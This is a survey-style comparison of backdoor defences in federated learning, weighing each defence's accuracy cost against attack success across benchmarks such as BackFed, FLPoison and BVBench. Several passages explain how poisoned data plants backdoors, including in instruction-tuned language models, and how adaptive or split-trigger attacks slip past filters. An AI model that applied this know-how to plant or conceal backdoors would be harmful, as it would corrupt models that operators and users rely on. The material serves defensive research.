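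The optimised trigger is a harder test than a fixed pattern, but Yan and colleagues did not design an attack against FedBAP itself. The search for a mask also assumes that the trigger covers roughly the same pixels in every image, but the position of the racing stripe that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used as a trigger depends on where the car is in the image.

### Giving clients separate parameters

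In Lockdown, a method from 2023, each client trains only a subset of the model's parameters and changes which parameters are in that subset to suit its own data. The server later prunes parameters that too few clients have chosen, because a backdoor should depend partly on parameters that only the attackers need. Here too, the server may prune the parameters that detect the rare disease, since only two of the ten hospitals have a reason to choose them.

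Obioma and colleagues tested Lockdown on CIFAR-10 with ten clients that all took part in every round. With data evenly mixed across clients, Lockdown's accuracy was 88.14%, compared with 88.36% for FedAvg under the same attack. With non-IID data, Lockdown's accuracy was 81.36% and FedAvg's was 85.74%, so the accuracy loss grew from 0.2 to 4.4 percentage points. Attack success also rose, from 6.4% to 10.8%. One would expect this if clients with different data choose different parameters, though the test doesn't show which parameters the server removed.

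### FeRA looks for uniform changes

Obioma and colleagues based their own filter, FeRA, on the idea that a backdoor makes the responses of a client's model less varied. The attacker trains the model to treat many different images alike whenever they carry the trigger. In the paper's experiments, this training also made the model's responses to clean images change more uniformly.

In each round, the server runs 64 images through the shared model and every client's model and records the activations just before the final layer. It flags a client that meets all three of these conditions:

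- The change in its activations varies less than the median client's.
- Its parameters are less closely aligned with the shared model than the median client's.
- Its similarity to its closest neighbour is among the highest 40%.

A separate check flags clients whose activations vary far more than the median, to catch attackers who enlarge their updates. FeRA multiplies a flagged client's update by 0.1 instead of rejecting it, so honest clients flagged by mistake keep a little influence. If it flagged both hospitals with cases of the rare disease, the model could still learn the disease, but the disease parameter would move by 0.02 per round, compared with 0.2 under FedAvg.

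The three conditions are relative, so some honest clients can meet them even when nobody attacks. If the measures were unrelated among honest clients, the filter would flag about 10% of honest clients (½ × ½ × 0.4). On evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data with no attacker, accuracy was still 88.42%, 0.29 points below FedAvg's 88.71%. Across six attacks, the average attack success rate was 2.2%. These tests may understate the accuracy loss because they began after 2,000 rounds of training and lasted only 100 more.

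The accuracy loss was larger with very uneven data. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2 and under the Neurotoxin attack, FeRA reached 84.05% accuracy and FedAvg 88.26%, a gap of 4.21 points. Obioma and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of learning from non-IID data, but FedAvg learned from the same data, so that difficulty alone can't explain the gap.

At a parameter of 0.5, FeRA's accuracy loss depends on which FedAvg figure is the baseline. The paper gives FedAvg's accuracy under Neurotoxin as 87.85% in one table and 90.16% in another, for what appears to be the same test. FeRA's accuracy is 87.16% in both tables, so the loss is either 0.7 or 3.0 percentage points.

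FeRA did fairly well against an attacker who knew about it. This attacker shortened the malicious updates, made them resemble honest ones and introduced the poison gradually. Attack success was 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and below 0.5% on four other data sets. FeRA had more trouble with extremely uneven data. When the parameter that controls unevenness was set to 0.1, three of eight ordinary attacks succeeded 12.8% to 18.7% of the time. Obioma and colleagues found that FeRA also works less well on small networks, whose activations carry less information.

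### FedSurrogate repairs suspect updates

Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, try to keep the useful parts of a malicious client's update as well. Their method relies on the observation that backdoors tend to concentrate in a few layers. In each round, the server works through four steps:

1. For every layer, it measures how much the clients' updates differ in direction, and selects the five layers with the most disagreement.
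2. It groups clients by their updates to those layers. The largest group becomes the trusted set, and all other clients become suspects.
3. It checks each client's record over past rounds, moves outliers out of the trusted set and clears some of the suspects.
4. For each remaining suspect, it replaces the five selected layers with those of the most similar trusted client and keeps the rest.

Trusted clients then get a weight of 1, cleared suspects 0.7 and repaired models 0.3. A wrongly suspected hospital would still contribute to most layers, but it would lose its changes to the layers where clients disagree most, and those layers may hold its unusual knowledge.

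Abacha and colleagues tested 20 clients, four of them malicious, with non-IID data. The table averages the results over three attacks and includes the losses they measured for FLAME. The last column covers FedSurrogate only.

| Data set | FedAvg accuracy | FedSurrogate accuracy | FedSurrogate loss | FLAME loss | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.16% | 99.10% | 0.06 points | 0.26 points | 0.09% |
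| Fashion-MNIST | 90.05% | 88.78% | 1.27 points | 3.26 points | 0.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.05% | 87.65% | 2.40 points | 6.75 points | 1.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.75% | 66.68% | 3.07 points | 13.00 points | 0.24% |

Abacha and colleagues report that FedSurrogate's accuracy is within 3 points of FedAvg's, but the gap on CIFAR-100 is very slightly larger. FedSurrogate wrongly flagged 1% to 9% of honest clients, while FLAME flagged about 32% on every data set. This lower rate probably explains much of the difference in accuracy between the two defences. When Abacha and colleagues added FedSurrogate's components one at a time on CIFAR-10, clearing wrongly suspected clients brought the largest gain, 1.56 points.

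Some of the remaining accuracy loss may come from losing correctly labelled data rather than from mistakes. In this simulation, malicious clients held a fifth of the data, and 70% of their examples were correctly labelled. FedAvg learned from all those examples, but any defence that suppresses the attackers loses some of them. An operator with no attackers wouldn't have this part of the loss.

Without attackers, however, the defence could cause a different problem by treating honest clients as malicious. The server clears a suspect only if its score is no higher than the median for all suspects, so it can clear only about half of them. If the grouping step left six honest clients outside the trusted set, the server would normally treat at least three of them as malicious. Abacha and colleagues list working well in attack-free rounds as a design goal, but they never ran the defended system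 without an attacker.

One experiment compared FedSurrogate under attack with FedAvg without an attack, using 20 to 100 clients. FedSurrogate was 1.21 to 3.87 points less accurate than this clean baseline, and the gap showed no upward trend as the number of clients rose. Attack success stayed between 1.39% and 2.49%. FedSurrogate's accuracy fell by about 10 points as the number of clients rose from 20 to 100, but FedAvg's fell almost as much, because each client had less data and a more uneven mix of it.

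The smaller accuracy gaps are hard to distinguish from chance. With 20 clients, FedAvg scored 89.20% without an attacker and 90.25% under attack. The attack is unlikely to have helped, so separate runs may differ by about a point. FedSurrogate scored 87.92%, which is 1.3 points below FedAvg without an attacker and 2.3 points below FedAvg under attack.

FedSurrogate also resisted two attacks designed with full knowledge of it, which succeeded at most 2.5% of the time. An existing critical-layer attack was no more successful at planting a backdoor, but it reduced accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, the server wrongly flagged 16.4% of honest clients under this attack, and accuracy fell to 84.7%. An attacker can therefore make a filter reduce accuracy even when the filter blocks the backdoor.

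The defence needs a clear majority of honest clients. Attack success was below 1.6% with up to 35% malicious clients, then rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%. Main-task accuracy stayed at 84% to 85% at the two higher levels, so the operator could not have detected the backdoor from it.

The method can't be implemented from the paper alone because the description of step 3 is inconsistent. According to the text, honest clients have high scores in this step, but the algorithm clears suspects with low scores. Abacha and colleagues have published their code, which should show which version is correct. They compare their method with seven other defences but not with FeRA, although the two papers share an author.

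### Removing poisoned examples before training

An honest client can also spread a backdoor. For example, a company that trains a language model on its users' conversations may collect poisoned data from a malicious user. If this happens at every company in a federation, a filter has no clean group of clients to rely on, and rejecting a client would discard mostly good data.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, address this problem for instruction tuning, which trains a language model on pairs of instructions and answers. Their method runs once, before training:

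1. Each client computes the gradient for every example separately, using a small set of parameters in the last layer, and converts it into frequencies, much as audio software splits a sound into low and high tones.
2. The client groups its examples by these frequencies and sends the server the average of its largest group.
3. The server groups the averages it receives and sends back the centre of the largest group.
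4. Each client adds this centre to its own data as an extra point, groups everything again, and keeps only the examples that fall into the same group as the centre.

The method works because a backdoor maps many different questions to one answer. Models learn such a simple rule quickly, and it shows up mainly in the low frequencies. Without the shared centre, clients whose data is mostly poisoned would mistake the poison for normal data. In one test, poison from two attackers dominated the data of 60% of the clients. The method found 98.8% of the poisoned examples with the shared centre and 11.1% without it.

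Zhao and colleagues also measured the cost on completely clean data, with 25 clients and exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that match the reference exactly:

| Question-answering data set | Without ProtegoFed | With ProtegoFed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 45.86% | 45.28% | 0.58 points |
| FreebaseQA | 64.95% | 64.05% | 0.90 points |
| CoQA | 73.09% | 72.29% | 0.80 points |
| NQ | 74.80% | 73.95% | 0.85 points |

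Each difference is small enough to be due to chance, but all four are losses, so the defence probably reduces accuracy by somewhat less than a point. The loss is small partly because a client keeps all its data if the first grouping finds no clear separation.

When 10% of the examples were poisoned, attack success under ProtegoFed was 0% in all 16 combinations of data set and attack. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean mostly left it above 90%. ProtegoFed was more accurate than undefended training in nine of the 16 cases.

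Deleting clean examples by mistake did little harm. For a model with one billion parameters, the paper's detection scores imply that nearly half of the deleted examples were clean, and that these made up roughly 9% of all the clean data. Accuracy was 27.15%, compared with 26.65% for undefended training on the poisoned data. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether the deleted examples included rare kinds of question.

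The test of ProtegoFed against an attacker who adapts to it is weak. Zhao and colleagues linked one trigger to four different answers to make the poison harder to detect, and the share of poisoned examples found fell to 62%. But this backdoor worked only 0.75% of the time even without a defence, so the test gives little evidence of how well ProtegoFed would work against a stealthy attack that succeeds.

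ProtegoFed also depends on clients following the procedure. When 40% of them were malicious and skipped the cleaning and sent misleading averages, the honest clients still found 99.5% of their own poisoned examples, but the malicious clients' updates planted a backdoor that worked 40.3% of the time. Adding FreqFed, a filter for client updates, reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero, but Zhao and colleagues don't report the combined system's accuracy.

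## How large is the cost when defences are tested under the same conditions?

Most of the losses described so far come from a defence's own developers, who each chose their own data, network and attacks. A benchmark runs many defences in one setup, so their losses can be compared. BackFed, the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, gives the clearest figures because they trained every defended model from scratch with no attacker. On handwritten characters, the accuracy loss ranged from 1.5 points for norm clipping to 64.6 for FoolsGold. The three rules with the smallest losses did nothing to stop a repeated backdoor attack.

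### Seven aggregation rules on the same data

The data set, FEMNIST, contains about 805,000 handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes. Each of its 3,550 writers is a client, and the data are non-IID because people's handwriting differs. The server picks 30 clients per round.

In the table below, RFA is a rule based on the geometric median. The last three columns give attack success rates for a fixed pattern, an edge-case attack and IBA, which uses an optimised trigger.

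| Rule | Accuracy, no attacker | Accuracy cost | Fixed pattern | Edge case | Optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 74.8% | – | 65.2% | 91.6% | 97.6% |
| Norm clipping | 73.3% | 1.5 points | 66.9% | 93.8% | 98.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 70.8% | 4.0 points | 85.6% | 93.0% | 99.9% |
| RFA | 68.9% | 5.9 points | 99.4% | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| Krum | 68.2% | 6.6 points | 0.2% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
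| Median | 54.1% | 20.7 points | 26.4% | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| Robust learning rate | 27.9% | 46.9 points | 0.2% | 0.0% | 73.9% |
| FoolsGold | 10.2% | 64.6 points | 98.3% | 95.0% | 99.8% |

Krum appears to offer the best trade-off between protection and accuracy if the attacker uses a fixed pattern, but it gave no protection against the edge-case attack. The robust learning rate stopped both attacks but lost more than 60% of FedAvg's accuracy.

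The accuracy and attack figures come from different runs. For the attack tests, Dao and colleagues started from a model that FedAvg had already trained, ran the defence for a while without attackers, and then made 10% of the clients malicious for 300 rounds. The robust learning rate's 0.2% attack figure and its 27.9% accuracy are therefore from different models. An operator who switches the defence on late might lose much less than 46.9 points. Some of the larger losses might also shrink with longer training, because a rule that only slows learning scores badly when training ends at a fixed round.

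FoolsGold's collapse is harder to explain, because Obioma and colleagues measured a loss of only 2.2 points for it on CIFAR-10. Poor settings or a coding error could have caused the collapse, and Dao and colleagues list possible implementation errors among BackFed's limitations.

The trimmed mean, RFA and FoolsGold lowered accuracy and also made the fixed-pattern attack more successful than it was with no defence. The server's learning rate, which the benchmark sets to 0.1 for every defence that uses one, may partly explain this. With FedAvg, a higher rate made the backdoor take hold faster and fade faster once the attack stopped. The trimmed mean shows the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where attack success was 82.6%, compared with 58.2% for FedAvg, but stayed above 50% for only 20 rounds after the attack, compared with 263 for FedAvg. If the trimmed mean ran at a higher rate than FedAvg, the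 comparison was not quite fair. On FEMNIST, however, the backdoor lasted about as long under the trimmed mean as under FedAvg, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation.

Norm clipping lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, and how much protection it gives depends on the attacker. When all the attackers sent greatly enlarged updates in a single round, clipping reduced attack success on FEMNIST from 87.6% to 0.5%. It did nothing against attackers who sent ordinary-sized updates over many rounds. Krum had the opposite weakness on CIFAR-10, where the single-round attack succeeded 75.8% of the time. The enlarged updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum tended to pick one of them.

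### Why a filter can reject many honest clients cheaply

Dao and colleagues also tested filters with no attackers present. DeepSight and RFLBAT group clients by features of their models or updates. BackdoorIndicator adds an artificial task to the shared model and screens clients by how their models perform on it. The version of Multi-Krum they tested was given the number of malicious updates in each round, which no real operator would have.

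| Filter | False positive rate | Accuracy | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLDetector | 5% | 74.1% | 0.7 points |
| DeepSight | 25.6% | 73.7% | 1.1 points |
| FLAME | 39.3% | 72.6% | 2.2 points |
| Multi-Krum | 0.0% | 72.5% | 2.3 points |
| RFLBAT | 7.7% | 70.7% | 4.1 points |
| BackdoorIndicator | 99.1% | 61.3% | 13.5 points |

FLAME rejected about 12 of the 30 honest writers in a typical round and lost little accuracy. If it rejects different writers each time, averaging 18 updates instead of 30 increases random error by only about 28% (a factor of $1/\sqrt{0.607}$). The writers also use the same alphabet, so the remaining updates contain nearly all the information that the rejected ones would have added. In the tests by Abacha and colleagues, where clients held different classes, FLAME rejected a smaller share of honest clients but lost 13 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100.

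BackdoorIndicator had a false positive rate of 99.1%, so it accepted only about one honest update every four rounds. Its model was still more accurate than the one trained with the median, which excludes no client but distorts the average in every round. For these data, learning from very few clients was apparently better than learning from a distorted combination of all of them.

With no attackers, the version of Multi-Krum in the table accepts every update, so it should be equivalent to FedAvg, but it scored 2.3 points lower. Unless the two runs differed in some other setting, losses of about 2 points in this benchmark, including those of FLAME and norm clipping, could be due to chance.

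Some of these filters reduced accuracy only slightly but also offered little protection. On CIFAR-10, FLAME caught 11.5% of malicious updates, and the fixed-pattern attack succeeded 84.2% of the time, compared with 58.2% under FedAvg. DeepSight caught 10.4%, and the attack succeeded 68.2% of the time. Multi-Krum, which was given the number of attackers, reduced attack success to 12.2%. Detection was much better on FEMNIST, where DeepSight caught 93.7% of malicious updates and FLAME 69.4%, but the benchmark doesn't report attack success rates for filters on that dataset.

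Attacks with optimised triggers beat most defences. On CIFAR-10, the IBA attack succeeded 100% of the time against all six filters and every aggregation rule except the robust learning rate, which held it to 60.8%. A3FL, which also optimises its trigger, was less consistent. Krum reduced its success rate to 31.9% and BackdoorIndicator reduced it to 17.2%, despite the claim in the paper's text that such attacks defeat all the filters.

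### How an attacked baseline hides the cost

In *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present FLPoison, a broader benchmark. They tested 17 defences against 15 attacks, with two data sets, two training methods, and both even and uneven data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. They report each defence's accuracy only under attack.

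The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a training method close to FedAvg, averaged over seven data-poisoning attacks, most of them backdoor attacks. Each cell gives main-task accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Rule | Evenly mixed data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 66.5% / 41.6% | 69.5% / 55.8% |
| Krum | 75.0% / 7.9% | 55.2% / 10.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 74.4% / 8.3% | 71.9% / 8.2% |
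| Median | 76.1% / 51.6% | 74.3% / 59.2% |
| FLTrust | 72.5% / 45.7% | 71.5% / 45.1% |
| FLAME | 76.0% / 21.4% | 68.9% / 20.3% |

With evenly mixed data, every defence in the table appears to raise accuracy by 6 to 10 points, probably because the attacks lowered the accuracy of the undefended baseline, the plain average. That baseline did better on non-IID data than on evenly mixed data, whereas the reverse happens without attackers. This suggests that the baseline mostly reflects how much harm the attacks did. Krum seems to gain 8.5 points on evenly mixed data and lose 14.3 on non-IID data, but neither number is its accuracy cost.

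Zhang and colleagues combine accuracy and protection in a single score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}} + 1 - \text{ASR}$$

FLAME and Multi-Krum came closest to the best possible score of 2, at about 1.75. The best defences scored about 1.8 with evenly mixed data and 1.6 with non-IID data. The paper therefore concludes that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data.

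This score can hide the accuracy cost completely. If both accuracies in the ratio are those of the defended system, the classifier that labels every picture "frog" is 10% accurate with and without an attack, so its ratio is 1. If the attacker wanted "bird", its attack success rate is 0 and its score is 2, the maximum. Dividing by FedAvg's accuracy without an attack would correct this. If that accuracy were 75%, the same classifier would score 1.13.

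FLAME's results also differ between the two benchmarks. It was among the best defences in FLPoison but made the fixed-pattern attack more successful in BackFed. In FLPoison, all clients take part in every round, so FLAME always receives updates from the same group. BackFed draws ten of 100 clients at random and starts the attack after the model has converged, when poisoned updates stand out less. An operator should therefore give more weight to the benchmark whose participation pattern matches the planned federation.

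Conditions can differ even within one benchmark. Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate for some defences that converged slowly on non-IID data. Their comparison leaves out FoolsGold and DeepSight, which failed to run on CIFAR-10 because their settings did not suit the dataset. Leaving out failed runs makes the defences as a group look more dependable than they are.

### The cost to the worst-off client

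Some federations have no server. Each client sends its model to its neighbours and combines the models it receives, so each ends up with its own model. A defence can therefore work well for most clients and badly for one.

Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, tested 13 defences in such federations. In the standard setup, 15% of the 20 clients are malicious, and each client exchanges models with ten neighbours. The benchmark reports the lowest accuracy and the highest attack success rate among the honest clients, which suits a hospital that cares more about its own model than about the average.

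More aggressive filtering didn't reliably give more protection. On evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data, DeepSight left the worst-off client with about 81% accuracy under all three attacks, compared with about 85% for the best defences, and gave only middling protection. UBAR, which tests neighbours' models by their distance from the client's own and by their loss on its data, was the least accurate defence on non-IID data. On traffic signs, its worst-off client had 79.5% to 83.0% accuracy, compared with about 94% for the trimmed mean. IBA succeeded there 40.2% of the time against UBAR and 66.4% against the trimmed mean. But on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, A3FL succeeded 81.9% of the time against UBAR, more than against any other defence.

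The main comparison has no undefended system, so it can be used to rank the defences but not to measure how much accuracy they lose. A smaller test includes FedAvg, which has no defence, under attack. On traffic signs, the lowest accuracy for any client was 94.7% with FedAvg, 93.5% with FLAME and 93.2% with ABALANCE, Bouchiha and colleagues' filter, which adapts its threshold during training. The highest attack success rates were 58.4% with FedAvg, 36.4% with FLAME and 7.4% with ABALANCE.

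ABALANCE seems effective in that test, with little loss of accuracy, but its protection depended on a minor training setting. When clients processed 16 images at a time instead of 32, attack success rose from 7.4% to 57.6%, while accuracy was 95.0%, almost the same as FedAvg's. No defence in the benchmark withstood IBA on CIFAR-10. Even the best result left one honest client with an attack success rate of 67.7%.

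### When the defence breaks the model

In a vertical federation, the participants hold different information about the same people. For example, an insurer, a clinic and a fitness-tracker maker might jointly predict a customer's health risk. All of them have to contribute to every prediction, so the insurer can't exclude a participant it suspects without rebuilding the system.

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* introduces BVBench, which compares eight defences and nine attacks on five data sets, with the data split realistically between parties. No defence managed to preserve performance on the main task, suppress the attack and restore correct answers on triggered inputs all at once.

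VFLIP, which tries to detect and repair suspicious contributions, had the lowest attack success rate on KUHAR, a data set of human movements, but it also reduced the main-task score from 62.81% to 0.31%. The table compares VFLIP's results on all five data sets with what a useless model would achieve. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input has an attack success rate of 100% if the attacker wants that answer and 0% otherwise, so its average rate over all possible targets is one divided by the number of classes.

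| Data set | Classes | Main-task score, undefended | Main-task score, VFLIP | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, VFLIP | Attack success, same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUHAR | 18 | 62.81% | 0.31% | 20.48% | 6.18% | 5.6% |
| PTB-XL | 5 | 41.86% | 5.12% | 49.48% | 24.44% | 20.0% |
| Satellite | 4 | 63.73% | 18.73% | 37.33% | 30.56% | 25.0% |
| Vehicle | 3 | 83.70% | 22.44% | 73.68% | 33.62% | 33.3% |
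| NUSWIDE | 2 | 78.08% | 41.94% | 82.80% | 50.00% | 50.0% |

VFLIP's attack success rate is close to that of the useless classifier on three of the five data sets, and exactly equal to it on NUSWIDE. The most likely explanation is that the defended model gave almost every input the same answer. On Satellite, VFLIP also cut attack success to below 10% for the three less common classes but raised it for the most common class, as would happen if the model usually answered with the most common class.

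Defences that kept the model useful on KUHAR gave less protection. GBD, a filter that works at prediction time, kept the main-task score at 59.98% but reduced attack success only from 20.48% to 15.23%. Simply rescaling the participants' contributions reduced attack success slightly more, to 13.58%, with a main-task score of 57.53%. It also restored the correct answer on more triggered inputs than any other defence, but still on only 37.15% of them.

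### How far can near-zero attack success be trusted?

A defence may appear to stop a backdoor because the test gives it information that no operator would have. *When Does Trust Help?* measured this effect in network intrusion detection, with ten clients, two of them malicious. Its defence, RepGuard, scores each client's model on a small, clean data set held by the server. With this data alone, attack success was 49%. It fell to 12% when RepGuard could also penalise models that responded to the attacker's exact trigger, applied to the clean data, but a real defender wouldn't know that trigger. The extra protection did not lower macro-F1, which was 0.655 before the change and 0.667 after it.

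The strength of the trigger mattered even more. In this study, a trigger adds a fixed amount to several measurements of network traffic. When that amount was 0.5, attack success was 40% under FedAvg and 10% under RepGuard. At 2 or more, it was close to 100% under both. Macro-F1 hardly changed over this range, so a developer could report almost any level of protection with a similar Macro-F1 by changing the trigger's strength.

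Formally private training reduced accuracy only slightly but didn't stop the backdoor. In the study, tightening the privacy guarantee from $\varepsilon = 16.5$ to $\varepsilon = 0.32$ lowered macro-F1 from 0.654 to 0.623 and attack success from 90% to 73%. The guarantee covers single training examples, so even the tightest setting puts no practical limit on a malicious client that poisons 100 of them.

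A low attack success rate can also come from an attack that fails even without a defence. When BackFed tested the distributed attack on FEMNIST, it succeeded 0.2% of the time against undefended FedAvg. The rate was also below 0.5% for all seven aggregation rules, so any of them would have looked almost perfect if this had been the only test. On one data set in the intrusion study, the attack success rate was 33% for undefended FedAvg and nearly 100% for the defended systems, because the undefended classifier was too weak to learn the backdoor well.

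Averages over many rounds can hide brief failures, as they did for FLIP. Dao and colleagues tested the robust learning rate on CIFAR-10 and measured an average success rate of 2.8% for the edge-case attack over the last 30 rounds of the attack. However, the rate reached 100% in at least one round of the run. The backdoor may have been working in that round, or the model may have been giving the target answer to every input.

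Tests of distributed attacks often miss part of the backdoor. None of the 15 papers using such an attack that Lian and colleagues examined tested whether individual pieces of the trigger still worked after the defence. In their experiments on models trained with separate pieces, the best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate. A defence that blocks only the full trigger could therefore leave several working triggers behind. The results also depended on tuning. With settings chosen for the full trigger, the split trigger's success rate was up to 56.1 points lower on small networks, but with equal tuning it did at least as well.

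Coding errors can bias results in either direction. Most of the attack code that Dao and colleagues examined added the trigger after preprocessing the image, although a real attacker can change only the original image. The official code for A3FL also allowed impossible pixel values, and correcting this made the attack much weaker. A mistake in the code for another attack, 3DFed, made that attack harder for DeepSight to detect. Errors like these make defences look weaker than they are, which could lead an operator to choose stricter settings and lose accuracy unnecessarily.

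Random variation is also large. The intrusion study first used three random seeds, which set the random choices in training, and later six. With six, the attack success rate against RepGuard on very uneven data rose from 36% to 48%, and a large, statistically significant advantage over FLTrust on another data set disappeared. The 48% result still had a standard deviation of 31 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 81%. Within a single run in BVBench, one attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0% between consecutive passes over the data and was back at 100% two passes later.

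## What do lightweight defences save, and what do they give up?

Besides lowering accuracy, a defence can take computing time and require the server to read clients' updates. Lightweight defences reduce both, often by inspecting only a small part of each update. On small models they can save only a fraction of a second per round, because even the slower aggregation rules are quick. On a language model with 355 million parameters, the saving could approach a minute per round. But some lose several points of accuracy or fail when there are many attackers, and one was never tested against backdoors by its developers.

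### Where the effort falls

A defence can add work in several places:

- **Server time.** Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates in every round.
- **Client time.** In later rounds, FedBAP clients do six times as much training as FedAvg clients.
- **Communication.** ProtegoFed adds one exchange of summaries before training begins.
- **Inference.** FLCert may have to run 500 models to make one prediction.
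- **Access to updates.** Krum has to read each client's whole update, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

Most of the evidence on lightweight defences concerns server time. With $N$ clients and $d$ parameters, Multi-Krum's work grows with $N^2d$ because it compares all $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of clients on every parameter. The work of counting signs for the robust learning rate grows with $Nd$. If a filter reads only $b$ values from each client, its work grows with $Nb$.

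For a small CIFAR-10 network with 537,610 parameters, the number of values to process per round is roughly:

| Method | Growth | 10 clients | 40 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | $N^2d$ | 24 million | 419 million |
| Sign counting | $Nd$ | 5.4 million | 21.5 million |
| Inspecting ten values per client | $Nb$ | 100 | 400 |

The last row overstates the saving, because the server still has to average the updates it accepts, and that work also grows with $Nd$. Replacing sign counting with an inspection that needs almost no computation therefore saves at most about half of the server's arithmetic.

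### A filter that reads ten numbers

Wilkerson and colleagues built a filter that inspects only the biases of the model's last layer. These biases are numbers that the model adds to its class scores, one per class, so a ten-class model has ten.

These numbers can reveal a backdoor because they respond to how often each label occurs. With the usual classification loss and plain gradient descent, one training step changes the bias for class $c$ by

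$$\Delta b_c = \eta\,(s_c - \bar{p}_c)$$

where $\eta$ is the client's learning rate, $s_c$ is the share of examples labelled $c$, and $\bar{p}_c$ is the average probability that the model gives to $c$. Suppose a client holds 500 pictures from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and relabels half of its dogs as horses. Horses now make up 15% of its labels and dogs 5%. If the model gives each class an average probability of 10%, the horse bias rises and the dog bias falls.

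In each round the server works through three steps:

1. It computes four statistics from each client's ten bias changes: the minimum, the maximum, the standard deviation and the skewness, which measures how lopsided the values are.
2. It accepts a client if its minimum is above the 75th percentile for all clients, its maximum is below the median, and either its standard deviation or its skewness is below the median.
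3. It averages the accepted updates. In a hybrid version, it also applies the robust learning rate to them.

A client whose biases hardly changed will tend to pass every test. The two hospitals with cases of the rare disease would tend to fail, because their labels raise the bias for that disease and the other eight hospitals' labels do not.

The next table gives main-task accuracy, then attack success rate, with 10% of clients malicious and evenly mixed data. All runs were under attack, so the differences from FedAvg do not reflect only the accuracy lost to the defences.

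| Test | FedAvg | Light filter | Hybrid | Lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network, 10 clients | 79.5% / 91.0% | 73.7% / 8.3% | 74.2% / 7.3% | 53.7% / 69.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9, 10 clients | 85.1% / 43.2% | 77.9% / 12.4% | 78.2% / 8.3% | 85.1% / 6.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network, 10 clients | 93.4% / 100% | 92.2% / 0.7% | 91.9% / 1.8% | 89.9% / 69.0% |
| CIFAR-10, small network, 40 clients, split trigger | 78.7% / 66.0% | 72.8% / 4.5% | 72.6% / 3.8% | 13.6% / 84.2% |

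On CIFAR-10 with ten clients, the light filter lost 5.8 and 7.2 points of accuracy, which is still substantial but far less than the more than 25 lost with the robust learning rate alone. With 40 clients, the much slower Multi-Krum did better overall. It kept accuracy at 77.0%, 4.2 points above the light filter, with almost the same attack success rate.

Lockdown, which gives clients separate subsets of parameters, was the best defence on ResNet-9 but failed on all the small networks. Wilkerson and colleagues say its vote on which parameters to keep becomes less reliable in small models. With 40 clients, the model's accuracy under Lockdown was barely above guessing. The 84.2% attack success rate in that test may therefore come from a broken model that labels most pictures as horses, rather than from a working backdoor. Lockdown also took the longest per round of the six methods they timed.

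### How many clients get through?

The paper's percentile settings are surprisingly strict. Only about a quarter of clients can have a minimum above the 75th percentile, so the filter accepts at most three clients out of ten, or ten out of 40, whether or not anyone is attacking. With one attacker among ten clients, it would reject at least six of the nine honest ones.

This could explain much of the lost accuracy. An average of three updates has about 80% more random error than an average of ten, and at most 30% of the training data contributes to each round. Accuracy fell less on Fashion-MNIST, an easier task that a model can learn well from less data. The explanation is unconfirmed because Wilkerson and colleagues don't report how many honest clients the filter rejected.

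The hybrid's results can't come from these settings. Its sign threshold for ten clients is 4, but three clients' signs can add up to at most 3. The server would therefore reverse every parameter in every round and the model would learn nothing useful, yet the hybrid reached 74.2% accuracy.

The 75 may be a mistake for 25, since the paper describes this test as excluding unusually large negative values. Even then, the test on the maximum would still reject at least half of the clients. With at most five clients left, nearly all of them would have to agree before the server followed their average. The hybrid probably used a lower sign threshold than the paper states, or different percentiles. An operator should check the published code before relying on either version.

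### More attackers, and attackers who know the filter

The choice between the light filter and the hybrid depends on the number of attackers. Wilkerson and colleagues compared them on Federated EMNIST, using digits written by 3,383 people, with 33 clients per round. Each cell shows main-task accuracy, then attack success rate. The paper's text doesn't report accuracy for two of the runs.

| Share of attackers | Light filter | Hybrid | Robust learning rate alone |
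|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.2% / 0.84% | 92.6% / 1.6% | 87.3% / 0.16% |
| 30% | – / 98.7% | 93.2% / 1.5% | – / 99.9% |

With 10% attackers, the hybrid lost 1.6 points of accuracy and gave no extra protection. With 30%, it worked although both of its parts failed on their own. About ten of the 33 clients were malicious in that case, enough to reach the sign threshold of 7 by themselves. The filter presumably removed enough of them to leave fewer than 7. An operator who doesn't know the share of attackers could accept the 1.6-point loss in case the share is high.

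Checking so few numbers also makes the filter easier to evade in principle, because an attacker only has to make those numbers look normal. Wilkerson and colleagues did not test the filter against an attacker who knew about it.

Partial inspection is claimed to reduce the risk to privacy, but the ten biases are among the more revealing numbers in an update because, by the formula above, they depend directly on how common each class is in a client's data. The biases in a hospital's update could give the server a rough idea of how many patients have each diagnosis. The hybrid also needs the signs of all the parameters, so it loses some of the benefit of partial inspection.

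### DeTrigger: faster than what?

A server could learn more from a client's model by reconstructing the trigger. *DeTrigger* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024) does this with gradients, which measure how changing each pixel of an image would shift the model's prediction towards a given class. The server averages these gradients over a small set of clean images. In a poisoned model, the strongest values tend to form a compact patch that resembles the trigger.

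The server then pastes the patch onto clean images. If the model's answers change to the suspected target, the server zeroes the weights that respond most strongly to the patch and keeps the rest of the client's model.

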